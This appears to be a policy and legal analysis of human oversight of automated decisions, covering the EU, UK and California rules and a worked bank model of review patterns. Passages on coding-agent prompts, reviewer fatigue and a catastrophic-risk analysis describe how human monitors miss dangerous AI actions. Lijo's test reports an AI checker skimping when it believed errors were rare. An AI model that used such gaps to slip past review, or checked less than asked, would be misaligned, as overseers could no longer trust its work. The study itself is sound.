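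CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, have been drafting a standard that covers human oversight. Once the EU publishes the reference to such a harmonised standard in its Official Journal, regulators must presume that a system built to the standard meets the requirements it covers. The European Commission originally wanted to tie the start of the high-risk duties to the readiness of supporting measures, but legislators chose fixed dates, according to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The duties will start on those dates even if the standard is late, and companies would then have to work out for themselves what "effectively" requires.

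Draft EU rules for medicine factories are more specific about what a human reviewer is for. The Commission published Annex 22, a proposed addition to its guidelines on good manufacturing practice, for consultation in July 2025. Under the draft, if a manufacturer has tested a model less thoroughly because an operator makes the final decision, it would have to keep records of the operator's part and might also need to have every output reviewed. The human review has to compensate for testing that the manufacturer did not do. This is safe only if operators catch the errors that testing would have found.

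### Two different humans in Article 22

Until the AI Act's duties begin, the main EU rule on human involvement in decisions about people is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Recital 71 cites the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. The EU's highest court, the CJEU, held in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) that Article 22 prohibits such decisions in principle, so it protects people even if they never invoke it.

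The prohibition has three exceptions. A company may automate the decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the company must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision.

Article 22 therefore gives humans two roles. In review before action, a person who takes part before the decision can keep it from being "solely" automated, and the prohibition then does not apply. In review after action, the affected person uses the right to human intervention once the system has decided alone. A company cannot substitute the second role for the first. An automated refusal remains solely automated even if the letter includes a telephone number for appeals, so the company still needs one of the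 three exceptions.

The later right also helps only people who know about it. In a survey by the Dutch data protection authority, nearly two in five Dutch residents did not know about it, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026). PPC Land also describes a Commission proposal of November 2025 that would turn Article 22 from an individual right into a set of conditions for automated decisions. A company could then automate a decision even if a human could have made it. Companies could also rely on the exceptions more easily, which would weaken their incentive to have a person review a decision before it takes effect. The proposal had not become law by August 2026.

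### When a score is already the decision

*OQ v Land Hessen*, the SCHUFA judgment, concerns a woman who could not get a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company, gave the lender negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to give her access to her data and delete entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the individual factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

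The court asked whether there was a decision, whether it was based solely on automated processing, and whether it had a significant effect. It read "decision" broadly enough to include the calculation of a score, and nobody disputed that SCHUFA's scoring was automated. The court found the effect significant, relying on the German court's finding that a bank refused a loan in almost all cases if the score was too low. It held that producing the score is itself an automated decision because the bank "draws strongly" on the score.

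The court was also concerned about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, OQ could not demand an explanation from SCHUFA, because SCHUFA would not have decided anything. The bank would have to explain a score whose workings it generally doesn't know.

Under the default test, the bank's employee was doing review before action, because the bank refused no one until it acted on the score. The court looked beyond this to how far the score determined the result. It did not set a percentage above which a bank relies too strongly on a score. An agreement rate alone would be a poor measure of that reliance, as it was for the Durham officers.

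### Uber's reviewers in Kraków

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered human reviewers more directly in April 2023, in a case where Uber had deactivated several drivers' accounts for alleged fraud without speaking to them first. Uber argued that the decisions were not automated because its Risk team in Kraków investigated every case by hand after software flagged possible fraud. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, the court held that Uber had not shown that this work was "much more than a purely symbolic act". Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023) also reports that the court rejected Uber's attempt to rely on a human in the loop.

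The court pointed out that there were no examples of the Risk team contacting a driver after the first warning and temporary block, then using that conversation to decide whether to make the block permanent. A driver may know things that the data do not show, such as why a trip took an odd route, although there are other ways to review a fraud signal. The ruling also means that a company needs evidence of what its reviewers did, not just a statement that somebody looked at each case.

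In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824.99 million for automated decisions about drivers between 2018 and 2022. Software had temporarily blocked drivers for suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and permanently blocked those whose ratings stayed low. The French regulator, CNIL, took part in the case, and its notice *Automated decisions* (2026) refers to a "complete absence of human intervention". The Dutch authority's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, said that "these decisions should have been looked at first by a human being", PPC Land reports.

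Sterling's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* reports that Uber says its policies include human reviews. Uber has appealed, and there was no final judgment as of October 2026, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. Human reviews may well have existed at some stage, as they did for the fraud cases in Kraków. But if a temporary block takes effect immediately, a later review cannot restore the shifts a driver has already missed.

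There is a case for blocking a driver before human review when the driver may be a danger to passengers, because waiting for a reviewer could be worse than a wrongful block. The case is much weaker for low ratings, which build up over many trips and leave plenty of time for someone to read the file first.

### Presence or preparation?

Baum and Laux argue that Article 14 of the AI Act can protect people better than Article 22 of the GDPR. They say Article 22, as worded, requires only that a human be present in the chain of decision, so an employee who approves everything without thinking could satisfy it. Article 14 requires the overseer to be effective. A trained supervisor who notices that a recruitment system has begun to reject everyone with a foreign degree, and stops it, may protect applicants better than a clerk who clicks "approve" 300 times.

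They are right about the wording, but courts and regulators already require more than a human's presence. The clerk would probably fail under the Amsterdam ruling, and the SCHUFA judgment shows that a bank's formal power to decide does not establish that the bank made the decision. Article 14 gives a rejected applicant no right to ask for a person. It is better suited to finding faults that affect many people, whereas Article 22 lets a person contest an individual result.

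Chiodo and colleagues consider both laws too simple. They read Article 22 as generally prohibiting trivial monitoring, where a human can only let the system finish or stop it, but they say that an endpoint action, where a human makes a single choice at the end, satisfies current guidance. They argue that the human may by then face an output from a black box, with no way to tell whether the system misused someone's religion or sex. They want the law to require some involved interaction, in which the system consults the human along the way.

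This would help a recruiter who knows that a two-year gap in a CV was parental leave. But Chiodo and colleagues concede that it would also blur responsibility. Asking more questions can also make each answer worse. In Anthropic's test of coding agents, people refused fewer dangerous commands after many prompts, and a recruiter who has to answer ten questions about each of 1,500 applicants would probably tire too.

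Baum and Laux propose an overseer who stands outside the decision and can judge it critically, while Chiodo and colleagues propose a human who is more involved in it. An outside overseer can more easily notice a pattern across many decisions, and an involved one can more easily supply a missing fact about a single case, so if a law required only one of them, some errors would be caught only by chance.

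### The UK's change from prohibition to safeguards

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* has since replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D. The new articles have applied since 5 February 2026 and are not retroactive, according to Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*.

Article 22A defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone assessing this must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling (the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics). A decision is significant if it has a legal or similarly significant effect on the person.

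Article 22B restricts significant automated decisions that use sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnic origin. These decisions are allowed only with explicit consent, or if there is a substantial public interest and either a contract requires the decision or a law requires or authorises it. The article also bars automated decisions that rely on "recognised legitimate interests", a list of purposes for which organisations may use data without weighing the effect on the individual.

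Other significant decisions no longer need a special exception. Under Article 22C, the organisation must tell people about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The UK regulator, the ICO, calls this a move from a prohibition with exceptions to "a right of challenge with safeguards" (quoted in Inside Privacy's *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision-Making Guidance*). UK law now generally allows an organisation to leave the decision to the system and offer review after action to those who ask.

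Article 22C sets no deadline for the human intervention, so an employer could take a month to reconsider a rejection, by which time the job could be filled. Under Article 22D, ministers can make regulations on how and when organisations must provide the safeguards, including a deadline. They can also specify that certain kinds of case do or do not count as having meaningful human involvement. Parliament has to approve such regulations, but they could change the meaning of this central term without a new Act.

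Huq (2026), in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, points out that the safeguards in Article 22C do not cover a decision with meaningful human involvement, even if AI materially influenced it. The article therefore gives people a right to contest a refusal by the system alone, but not a refusal by an official acting on the system's advice. Public bodies, unlike private employers and banks, still have a public-law duty to take reasonable steps to obtain the information they need for a decision, which Huq discusses as the *Tameside* duty. An official who signs a recommendation without checking an obvious gap in the file could breach it.

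### What makes involvement meaningful

The ICO explains its reading of "meaningful" in draft guidance, on which it consulted from March to May 2026. According to the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), the person must:

- review the decision at a point where this can affect the outcome;
- be able to influence the outcome, with discretion and authority to change it;
- have suitable training and understand the system's logic, limits and risks;
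- take into account the relevant data and factors behind the decision.

The person must do this for every decision, before the organisation applies it. Spot checks are not enough, because the decisions nobody checks have no human involvement. Designing the system or typing in the data does not count as involvement. The ICO also tells organisations to record how the human took part.

These conditions require review before action in every case. Under override, refusals that an officer does not open before six o'clock are solely automated. Under fallback, so are all the ordinary cases that the system decides itself. The ICO gives the example of a bank that raises credit limits automatically and involves a person only if the customer objects. It classifies this as automated decision-making.

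The draft exempts software that applies simple rules set by people. If a business decides in advance which payment cards to accept, software that rejects other cards is not making a decision. Michigan's fraud system also followed rules written by officials, but it evaluated each claimant's earnings and answers, so it would probably count as making decisions. If the exemption covered systems like Michigan's, any system whose thresholds a committee had approved could avoid the law.

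The draft leaves open how the ICO would tell a careful reviewer from a careless one with the same training and powers. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) notes evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

The same Act contains two other tests. Police forces may withhold the usual safeguards if, for example, telling a suspect about a decision would harm an investigation. They must then reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, with meaningful human involvement. This is compulsory review after action. It can protect people better than an appeal, since it covers every such decision and doesn't depend on the suspect knowing about the decision.

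A decision by the intelligence services counts as entirely automated only if the process gives no human "an opportunity" to accept, reject or influence it. A decision that an officer could have stopped would therefore not count, even if the officer never looked at it. The intelligence services can meet their test with override, while an employer or a bank must have someone review each decision.

### California's three conditions and its appeal route

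California's rules come from its privacy regulator, the California Privacy Protection Agency, and businesses must comply with them from 1 January 2027. They cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making in significant decisions, such as those about jobs, housing, education, healthcare and lending. A business falls outside the rules if its process has human involvement, which means that a reviewer knows how to interpret and use the output, reviews and analyses it together with any other relevant information, and has the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

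Some of the earlier cases could fail these conditions. A recruiter who doesn't know that a score of 60 gives no information about an applicant's honesty fails the first, and one who sees only the score fails the second. CSG's proposed design for Michigan would probably fail the third, because an examiner would have needed a manager's approval to disagree with the system. It is less clear how the second condition applies when the relevant information is missing from the file, as weekly wage records often were in Michigan.

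If the process lacks human involvement, the business must notify people before it uses the technology, explain on request how it reached a decision, and generally let people opt out. It doesn't have to offer the opt-out if it lets people appeal to a human and explains how to do so. The reviewer must understand the output, consider the relevant information, including anything the person submits, and have the authority to change the decision. The decision can take effect before the appeal is resolved, as it can during a complaint under the EU's Digital Services Act.

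In California, review before action takes a business outside the rules altogether, while review after action on appeal removes only the duty to offer an opt-out. The affected person can avoid an automated decision by opting out, but can appeal only after receiving it.

None of these tests measures results. The very experienced radiologists studied by Dratsch and colleagues would have met all three Californian conditions, yet they failed to catch most of the wrong suggestions. In these laws, "meaningful" means that a person considered the decision and was in a position to change it. "Effective" in the AI Act goes further because oversight under the Act is meant to prevent or minimise risks, but the Act does not specify how much risk must be reduced.

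### Moving the recruiter

Suppose an employer receives 2,000 job applications and uses a system that scores them and marks 1,500 for rejection. In one version, a recruiter reads each of the 1,500 applications and makes the decision before any rejection goes out. In the other, the system sends the rejections immediately, and a recruiter reviews the applications of people who ask for a review.

| Law | Recruiter decides first | Recruiter reviews on request |
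|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Does not apply | Prohibited unless an exception applies; applicants then have a right to human intervention under the contract and consent exceptions |
| UK, Articles 22A to 22D | Restrictions and safeguards do not apply | Usually allowed with the four safeguards; stricter for sensitive data |
| California, from January 2027 | Rules on automated decisions do not apply | Notice and explanation; opt-out unless the employer offers a human appeal or qualifies for another exception |
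| AI Act, from December 2027 | Articles 14 and 26(2) apply | Articles 14 and 26(2) apply |

The first column assumes the recruiter's involvement is meaningful. In California, the employer might not need the appeal route in the second column. A separate exception covers hiring tools that assess only an applicant's ability to do the job, work as intended and do not unlawfully discriminate.

Moving the recruiter's review from before a rejection to after it changes almost everything under data protection law but little under the AI Act, which treats the system as high-risk either way. The employer would still have to change how it meets Article 14. A recruiter who decides before any rejection needs a clear explanation of each score and enough time to question it. If the recruiter reviews rejections afterwards, someone also has to monitor the ones that nobody contests.

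The move also changes how much staff time the employer needs. At two minutes a file, reading all 1,500 takes 50 hours. If 5 per cent of the rejected applicants ask for a review and each review takes 20 minutes, the total is 25 hours. Those 75 applicants get a much more careful review, but nobody looks at the other 1,425 files.

In a third version, which costs less than the other two, the recruiter clicks through the 1,500 rejections at five seconds each and finishes in about two hours. In law this probably belongs in the second column, as in Uber's Amsterdam case, even though on paper it fits the first, where the employer has no duty to justify automation, provide safeguards or offer an appeal. An applicant who receives a letter signed by a recruiter can't easily tell the difference, but the employer can, because its software can record how long each file was open and how often the recruiter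 disagreed with the score.

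## How much harm each pattern prevents: a worked comparison

An organisation deciding where to put its reviewers needs some idea of how much harm each pattern would prevent. Suppose a bank's system makes 10,000 lending decisions a day and gets 2 per cent of them wrong, which is 200 errors. All the bank's figures are illustrative, and for simplicity every error does the same harm.

### One bank, four results

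The share of harm prevented depends on different things in each pattern:

- Under review before action it is c, the catch rate.
- Under review after action it is k × c × r, where k is the coverage and r is the share of the harm that the bank can still reverse when it finds the error.
- Under override it is n × t × a, where n is the chance that the person notices the error, t is the chance that there is then enough time to intervene, and a is the chance that the person does so.
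- Under fallback it is s × h, where s is the share of errors that the system itself flags and h is the chance that the human then gets the case right.

| Pattern | Illustrative values | Harm prevented | Equivalent errors left | Staff hours a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review before action | c = 0.6 | 60% | 80 | 500 |
| Review after action | k = 0.05, c = 0.8, r = 0.5 | 2% | 196 | 25 |
| Override | n = 0.5, t = 0.6, a = 0.9 | 27% | 146 | 80 |
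| Fallback | s = 0.3, h = 0.9 | 27% | 146 | 83 |

The hours are based on three-minute reviews, ten supervisors who each watch the outgoing decisions for eight hours, and 500 files that the system hands over, which take ten minutes each. The remaining errors are given as "equivalent" errors because review after action undoes only part of the harm. A sample of 500 decisions contains about 10 errors. Reviewers find 8 of them and undo half the harm of each, which is equivalent to preventing 4.

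The ranking of the patterns depends on the values assumed. If the bank's reviewers caught only 13.6 per cent of errors, the same share of dangerous commands that Anthropic's paid testers caught, review before action would leave 173 errors. It would do worse than override and cost six times as much. Even if review after action covered every decision, it would prevent only 40 per cent of the harm, because half of the harm would already be irreversible.

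Override works only if three steps succeed in turn, so even if each has a 90 per cent chance of success, override prevents only 73 per cent of the harm. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of catastrophic risks, similarly separates the chance of detecting dangerous behaviour in time from the chance of then intervening successfully. It counts detection as timely only if an effective response is still possible.

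### What three minutes of checking buys

A reviewer's catch rate depends on how long they spend checking. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) uses a model from search theory in which each extra minute of checking finds the same fraction of the errors that remain. If reviewers find 60 per cent of the bank's errors with three minutes per check, they find 84 per cent with six. That leaves 32 errors instead of 80 but takes 1,000 staff hours. With half a minute, they find only 14 per cent.

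The ten supervisors have about 29 seconds for each decision, so a 50 per cent chance of noticing an error is realistic only if their screens highlight suspicious cases. If they noticed 14 per cent of errors, override would prevent about 15 errors a day instead of 54.

Lijo's model also predicts that a better system may not lead to fewer errors after review. Reviewers who weigh their time against the harm a missed error would do will check less as errors become rarer. Suppose three minutes is the best checking time when 2 per cent of outputs are wrong. If the error rate falls to 1 per cent, the best time falls to about 44 seconds and 80 errors a day still get through, so the bank saves a lot of staff time but its applicants are no safer. The exact result depends on the assumed search curve, but Lijo shows that under any such curve, reviewers who trust a system too much will check less and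 miss more.

Lijo tested this prediction on an AI model that checked figures in financial briefs. When told that errors were a tenth as common as they really were, the model checked seven fewer of the nine figures. It let a wrong figure through in 22.5 per cent of briefs, compared with none when given the true rate. This result is not direct evidence about human reviewers.

Studies of people support the same conclusion. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications on visual search. When targets were rare, people became much less willing to report one, although their ability to tell targets from other objects did not reliably change. The shift was larger when people learned after every case whether they had been right. Bank reviewers rarely get such feedback, so experiments that provided it may exaggerate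 the effect for them. Small studies also reported larger shifts, which may reflect publication bias. Even so, Jeremy Wolfe's warning about rare cancers probably applies to the bank's rare errors too.

*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) gives figures from a real high-volume review at the Los Angeles Superior Court. Attorneys there spend an average of four minutes checking more than a dozen legal requirements before a judge rules against an alleged debtor who has not responded. Of 188 judgments the court had granted, 4 per cent had defects that should have prevented them. The research assistants who audited the files took 14.1 minutes per case. The audit does not give a catch rate because it left out defective requests that the court had rejected.

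The bank would need 63 people working eight hours a day to spend three minutes on every decision. Naito (2026) points out in *Flow-by-Flow* that careful review is possible only while the number of cases multiplied by the time per case stays within the available staff time. If the work grows by 30 per cent a year, doubling the staff once postpones the shortfall by only 2.6 years.

With only 250 staff hours, the bank could review half the files for three minutes each and catch 60 errors, or review all of them for 90 seconds each and catch about 74, according to the search model. Fatigue could reverse that advantage. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a person reviewing 125 actions by a coding agent. The reviewer was fully reliable for the first 25 actions and less reliable with each one after that. Of the dangerous actions, 57 per cent got through when the reviewer judged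 every action, compared with 42 per cent when software passed on only the riskiest 64 per cent of actions. Turan assumed this rate of fatigue rather than measuring it in people.

### Correct outputs wrongly changed

The formulas above leave out the errors that reviewers introduce. The bank's system gets 9,800 decisions a day right. If reviewers wrongly overturn 1 per cent of them, they create 98 new errors. With the 80 system errors they miss, the total is 178 wrong decisions a day, only 22 fewer than with no review. If they overturn more than about 1.2 per cent, review adds more errors than it removes.

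The mammogram readers studied by Sossavi and colleagues corrected 48 per cent of wrong first readings and overturned 5 per cent of correct ones. At those rates, the bank's reviewers would correct 96 errors and introduce 490 new ones. They would probably overturn fewer correct decisions than that, because people raise fewer false alarms when errors are rare, but then they would miss more real errors.

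Telling reviewers to be stricter or more lenient does not remove this trade-off. In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) asked 12 experts to check an AI system's scores for teaching videos, including some scores the researchers had deliberately made wrong. The experts' ratings would rank a planted error as less credible than a correct score about 77 per cent of the time. Reviewers with that ability can catch more errors only by rejecting more correct outputs.

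The two kinds of mistake may also do different amounts of harm. A programmer who refuses a harmless command loses a minute, so 98 such refusals may be worth it to stop one deletion of a database. Wrongly refusing a loan may do as much harm as wrongly granting one. The bank should therefore weight each new error by its harm before comparing it with the errors that review removes.

According to *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026), review is worth its cost if the reduction in the error rate, multiplied by the loss from one error, is greater than the cost of reviewing a case. The bank spends 500 hours to prevent 120 errors, or just over four hours per error. After subtracting the 98 new errors, the net reduction is only 22 errors, or nearly 23 hours per error.

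### When the system picks the cases

Fallback is cheaper than reviewing everything because staff see only 500 files. But the 9,500 decisions they do not see still contain 140 errors, an error rate of 1.5 per cent instead of 2. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) gives the general formula. If e is the original error rate and b is the share of cases handed over, the error rate among the rest is

e × (1 − s) / (1 − b)

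The closest published model of selective review concerns SNAP, the US food-aid programme. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) simulates staff who correct caseworkers' mistakes before the state pays benefits. In the simulation, the AI flags 80 per cent of the errors it could detect from the file and reviewers correct 80 per cent of those, so 64 per cent of detectable errors are corrected, the same calculation as s × h. Checking a flag takes five minutes, while searching one section of a file without a flag takes ten and succeeds half the time.

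The simulation also shows the limits of flags. The AI cannot flag income from a job that the applicant never mentioned, because nothing in the file reveals it. Of 27 jurisdictions with payment error rates of 6 per cent or more, flags alone brought 19 below that threshold. Combining flags with risk scores and ordinary checks of unflagged files brought 26 below it, and typically cost about a seventh as much as choosing files by risk score alone. However, Chohlas-Wood assumed the detection and correction rates, treated them as independent, and counted only the staff time that false flags take up.

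*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) poses a more serious challenge to the fallback formula. On the questions where an AI model was least confident, people working alone were right 28.4 per cent of the time and the model 37.7 per cent, so handing those questions to people would have lowered accuracy. The model's confidence was also a poor guide to its errors, because it was similar for right and wrong answers. Across all test questions, choosing between the human and AI answers by confidence raised accuracy only from 68.9 to 69.3 per cent.

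The participants were online recruits answering difficult questions, and trained loan officers should do better on loans. But the bank's h of 0.9 is generous. At 0.284, fallback would prevent 17 errors instead of 54. Even at 0.9, the benefit may be small. If 440 of the 500 files handed over had correct outputs and staff get 10 per cent of those wrong, they create 44 errors while correcting 54. A bank should therefore compare its staff with the system on the files it hands over before assuming that staff are safer.

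### What 150 random cases can show

The formula for review after action leaves out the benefit of finding one fault that causes many errors, as Michigan's averaged wages did. If an outdated data feed causes half of the bank's errors, repairing it prevents 100 errors a day from then on.

If e is the error rate and m is the number of randomly chosen cases, the chance that the sample contains at least one error is

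1 − (1 − e)^m

With an error rate of 2 per cent, 150 cases have about a 95 per cent chance of containing at least one error. At 0.1 per cent, the chance is only about 14 per cent, and the bank would need roughly 3,000 cases to reach 95 per cent. Lijo uses the same arithmetic to calculate how many drafts must be checked to show that a system no longer needs checking. The number is about three divided by the error rate the organisation will accept, and all of those drafts must be free of errors.

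Finding no errors in 150 cases is therefore evidence that the error rate is below about 2 per cent, but not that it is close to zero. The calculation also assumes that reviewers recognise every error in the sample. If they recognise only 80 per cent of errors and the true error rate is 2 per cent, the chance of finding at least one error falls from 95 to 91 per cent.

Larger samples can also show whether the system is getting worse. A daily sample of 500 would contain between 4 and 16 errors on about 19 days in 20, so 20 errors in one day would be a good reason to investigate. But a fault that affects only ten applicants a day has a 40 per cent chance of appearing in that day's sample.

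### Safeguards that fail together

Many organisations combine patterns. If two safeguards fail independently, the share of errors that gets past both is the product of the shares that get past each. Override and fallback each let 73 per cent of the bank's errors through, so together they would let through 53 per cent, or 107 errors. But if both catch the same 54 errors, 146 get through, the same number as with either safeguard alone. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) also states the condition of independence for layered safeguards, and recommends dividing them among different mechanisms, AI models and organisations.

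Failures can be linked even when reviewers never influence each other. Suppose two loan officers each catch 60 per cent of the 200 errors. If their failures were independent, only 32 errors would get past both. But suppose 100 of the errors are obvious from the file, and each officer catches 90 per cent of them. The other 100 depend on facts missing from the file, such as a debt repaid two years ago, and each officer catches 30 per cent of those. Each officer still catches 60 per cent overall, but 50 errors get past both, and 49 of them depend on the missing facts. A third officer reading the same files would help much less than a phone call to the applicant. Michigan's fraud investigators had this problem when they worked from the same averaged wages as the computer.

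Experiments on pairs of people are more encouraging. In *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024), people searched simulated mammograms for a rare letter. People working alone found 39.8 per cent of the targets, so two people working independently should find about 64 per cent between them. Pairs who could not see each other's marks found 70.9 per cent. They beat the prediction because each member found slightly more than the people working alone, though that difference could be due to chance. Pairs also raised more false alarms, an average of 3.0 over 320 images compared with 1.6 for one person.

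In Cymek's other experiment, the second inspector saw marks that supposedly came from the first. Second inspectors spent 7.0 seconds on each image, compared with 8.9 for first inspectors, which suggests that seeing a colleague's answer reduces effort. The pairs still found clearly more targets than one person. But Cymek also cites two aviation studies in which pairs detected no more autopilot failures than people working alone.

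An AI system and its reviewer can also get the same cases wrong, as they did in the heart-sound experiment by Schlicker and colleagues. A hospital that multiplied the AI's usual error rate by doctors' unaided error rate would therefore underestimate how many errors reach patients.

### The six cases compared

The six cases had different weak points in the formulas. For doctors and programmers, the weak point was the catch rate; in Michigan, it was the share of harm still reversible; for Uber's driver, it was the chance of noticing in time; and for Waymo, it was the chance that the human copes. The published figures for VioGén do not show which step of the override fails most often.

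| Case | If the human does nothing | Main protection | Observed failure | What the pattern could not have stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors checking AI readings (review before action) | The reading leads to no diagnosis or recall | The doctor's own judgment | Doctors caught 58% of errors when the heart-sound AI was always wrong | A cancer that neither the AI nor the doctor can see |
| Prompts for coding agents (review before action) | The command does not run | The user's refusal | Paid testers refused 13.6% of planted dangerous commands | Damage that depends on facts missing from the prompt |
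| Michigan's fraud findings (review after action) | The finding stands and the state collects the money | Appeals and later re-examination | The state reversed about 70% of the findings it re-examined, some after it had taken the money | Months without the money, or a bankruptcy in the meantime |
| VioGén in Spain (override) | The computed risk level applies | The officer's power to raise the level | Police accepted a low score for Lobna Hemid, whose husband killed her seven weeks later | Violence against women who never contact the police |
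| Uber's test car (override) | The car drives on | The driver's brakes and steering | The driver looked up about one second before impact | A hazard that appears too late for any driver to react |
| Waymo's robotaxis (fallback) | The car waits, possibly in traffic | Remote staff and a safe stop | Requests outran the staff, and stopped cars blocked emergency vehicles | A mistake the car makes without asking for help |

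## What a claim of human oversight must state, and how to test it

A bank might write "all decisions are subject to human oversight" in a tender, in a reply to its regulator or at the foot of a refusal letter. Each of these banks could write it truthfully about its loan refusals:

- An officer reads every file and approves each refusal before the letter goes out.
- An officer opens 20 files out of 400 and releases the whole batch.
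- The letters go out at six o'clock unless an officer stops one.
- An officer checks one refusal in a hundred the following month.
- Nobody looks at a refusal unless the applicant appeals.
- The system decides alone and passes on only the files it cannot handle.
- A manager looks at a chart of refusal rates every quarter.

Several of these arrangements are incompatible. For example, a letter cannot both wait for an officer and go out at six o'clock regardless. The sentence fits them all because "subject to" can mean that a person read the file or only that a person was entitled to read it.

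Suppose a regulator finds a refusal whose file nobody opened. The bank can answer that the applicant could have appealed or, if she didn't know she could, that a manager would have noticed an unusual rise in refusals. No single file can therefore prove the sentence false. The sentence also doesn't help a buyer compare two scoring systems, because careful and careless suppliers would both write it. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, warn that without concrete standards "virtually any implementation could be considered compliant". They especially worry about audits that accept a justification after the fact, since any arrangement can look like the best possible one in hindsight.

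The usual labels do not solve this. In June 2026 the Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body that monitors the financial system, proposed a menu of 12 "sound practices" for the use of AI (FSB, 2026). The practice on human oversight lists six common forms. Under "human-on-the-loop", the FSB includes both overriding an output and answering an alert from a chatbot that has detected a frustrated customer. The first is override and the second is fallback, so a bank that used this label would not tell readers whether its staff look for problems or wait for the system to report them.

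### A claim that an outsider can check

The bank could instead write: "No refusal of a personal loan takes effect until a loan officer has read the file and approved the refusal. If no officer acts, the application stays open." One refusal letter sent without an officer's approval would prove this false. The full claim needs more detail, shown here with invented figures.

| What the bank must state | Example for loan refusals |
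|---|---|
| Decision covered | Every refusal of a personal loan of up to £20,000, about 400 a day, but no approvals or credit limits |
| Pattern | Review before action, plus review after action if the applicant asks |
| Default | If no officer approves the refusal, no letter goes out |
| Reviewer's role and competence | A loan officer with at least a year's experience of assessing applications without the system, and yearly training on its known errors |
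| Information shown | The application, bank statements and dated credit entries; the score and its main reasons appear once the officer has recorded a first view |
| Time allowed | Six minutes a file on average, and at most five hours of review a day |
| Authority | The officer can grant the loan, change the amount or ask for documents without a manager's consent |
| Coverage | Officers open all refusals one by one, with no batch approval |
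| Period for reversal | The applicant has 60 days to ask for a second officer, who answers within five working days; if she succeeds, she gets the interest rate first on offer |
| Handover triggers | The system makes no proposal if income records conflict, if a decisive debt entry is more than a year old, or if a data feed fails |
| Staffing at peak | Eight officers for 400 files a day, and four trained reserves for up to 600; beyond that, files wait and the bank tells the applicants |
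| Records kept | The officer's name, first view and final decision, and the times at which the file was opened and closed |

A reader can check some of these entries against each other. Four hundred files at six minutes each take 40 hours, or five hours each for eight officers. If the bank had only four officers, each would have to review for ten hours a day, and the reader could reject the claim from these figures alone.

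The triggers also matter to the applicant whose file still shows a debt she repaid two years ago. Because the entry is old, her file would go to an officer with no refusal proposed, and the officer could ask her for proof of repayment.

She needs only some of the twelve entries. The bank's letter should tell her whether a person read her file before the bank decided, what that person could see, how she can ask for another officer, and the deadline for asking. The FSB similarly suggests that firms consider telling customers when AI might materially influence a decision about them, and what rights they have to an explanation or to challenge the decision.

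Gaube and colleagues offer a template that an organisation can use to document its own oversight. It covers the task, the AI system, the people who use it and their organisation. It also covers the overseers, including their skills, authority, tools and reporting lines, and how they monitor, assess risk, decide and intervene. Gaube and colleagues tried the template on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, writing down the roles exposed a risk that two official overseers would each leave a problem to the other. The template has no heading for what happens if the overseer does nothing, so a company that uses it should add one.

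Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, and distinguish three increasingly demanding aims. In handover, people take over when the system fails or reaches its limits. In error detection, they find and correct wrong outputs. In synergy, they rely on the system when it is right and intervene when it is wrong; in the full sense, the person and the system together do better than either alone. A claim should state which aim the company promises to meet, because each needs different evidence. To show full synergy, the bank would have to compare officers alone, the system alone and the two together on the same files. The claim in the table covers handover in the cases listed as triggers and error detection in the rest, but not synergy.

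### Authority on paper and in practice

Some entries are harder to verify than others. An inspector can confirm the default by leaving a test file untouched, but a written policy is poor evidence that officers feel free to disagree. Much of the EDPS's 2025 report is about assumptions like this that fail in practice.

An agency can truthfully fill in the "authority" entry even when working conditions discourage staff from using that authority. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's employment service used a system that sorted job seekers into three groups, which determined how much help they got. Advisers had the authority to change a job seeker's group, but they had heavy workloads, little training and no clear guidance on when to use it. Some local managers discouraged or forbade changes because they feared scrutiny from above. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which matched tax and welfare records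 from 2016 to 2019, staff were formally responsible for checking debt notices. Many processed them without a proper check, partly because their targets rewarded the number of notices issued.

Staff may also share their employer's priorities without being told to. The EDPS cites an experiment in which 1,400 recruitment and lending professionals were no more likely to follow an AI system's fair recommendations than its unfair ones. They tended to put the company's interests before fairness. A test that contained only errors costly to the bank would therefore be a poor measure of how well officers protect applicants.

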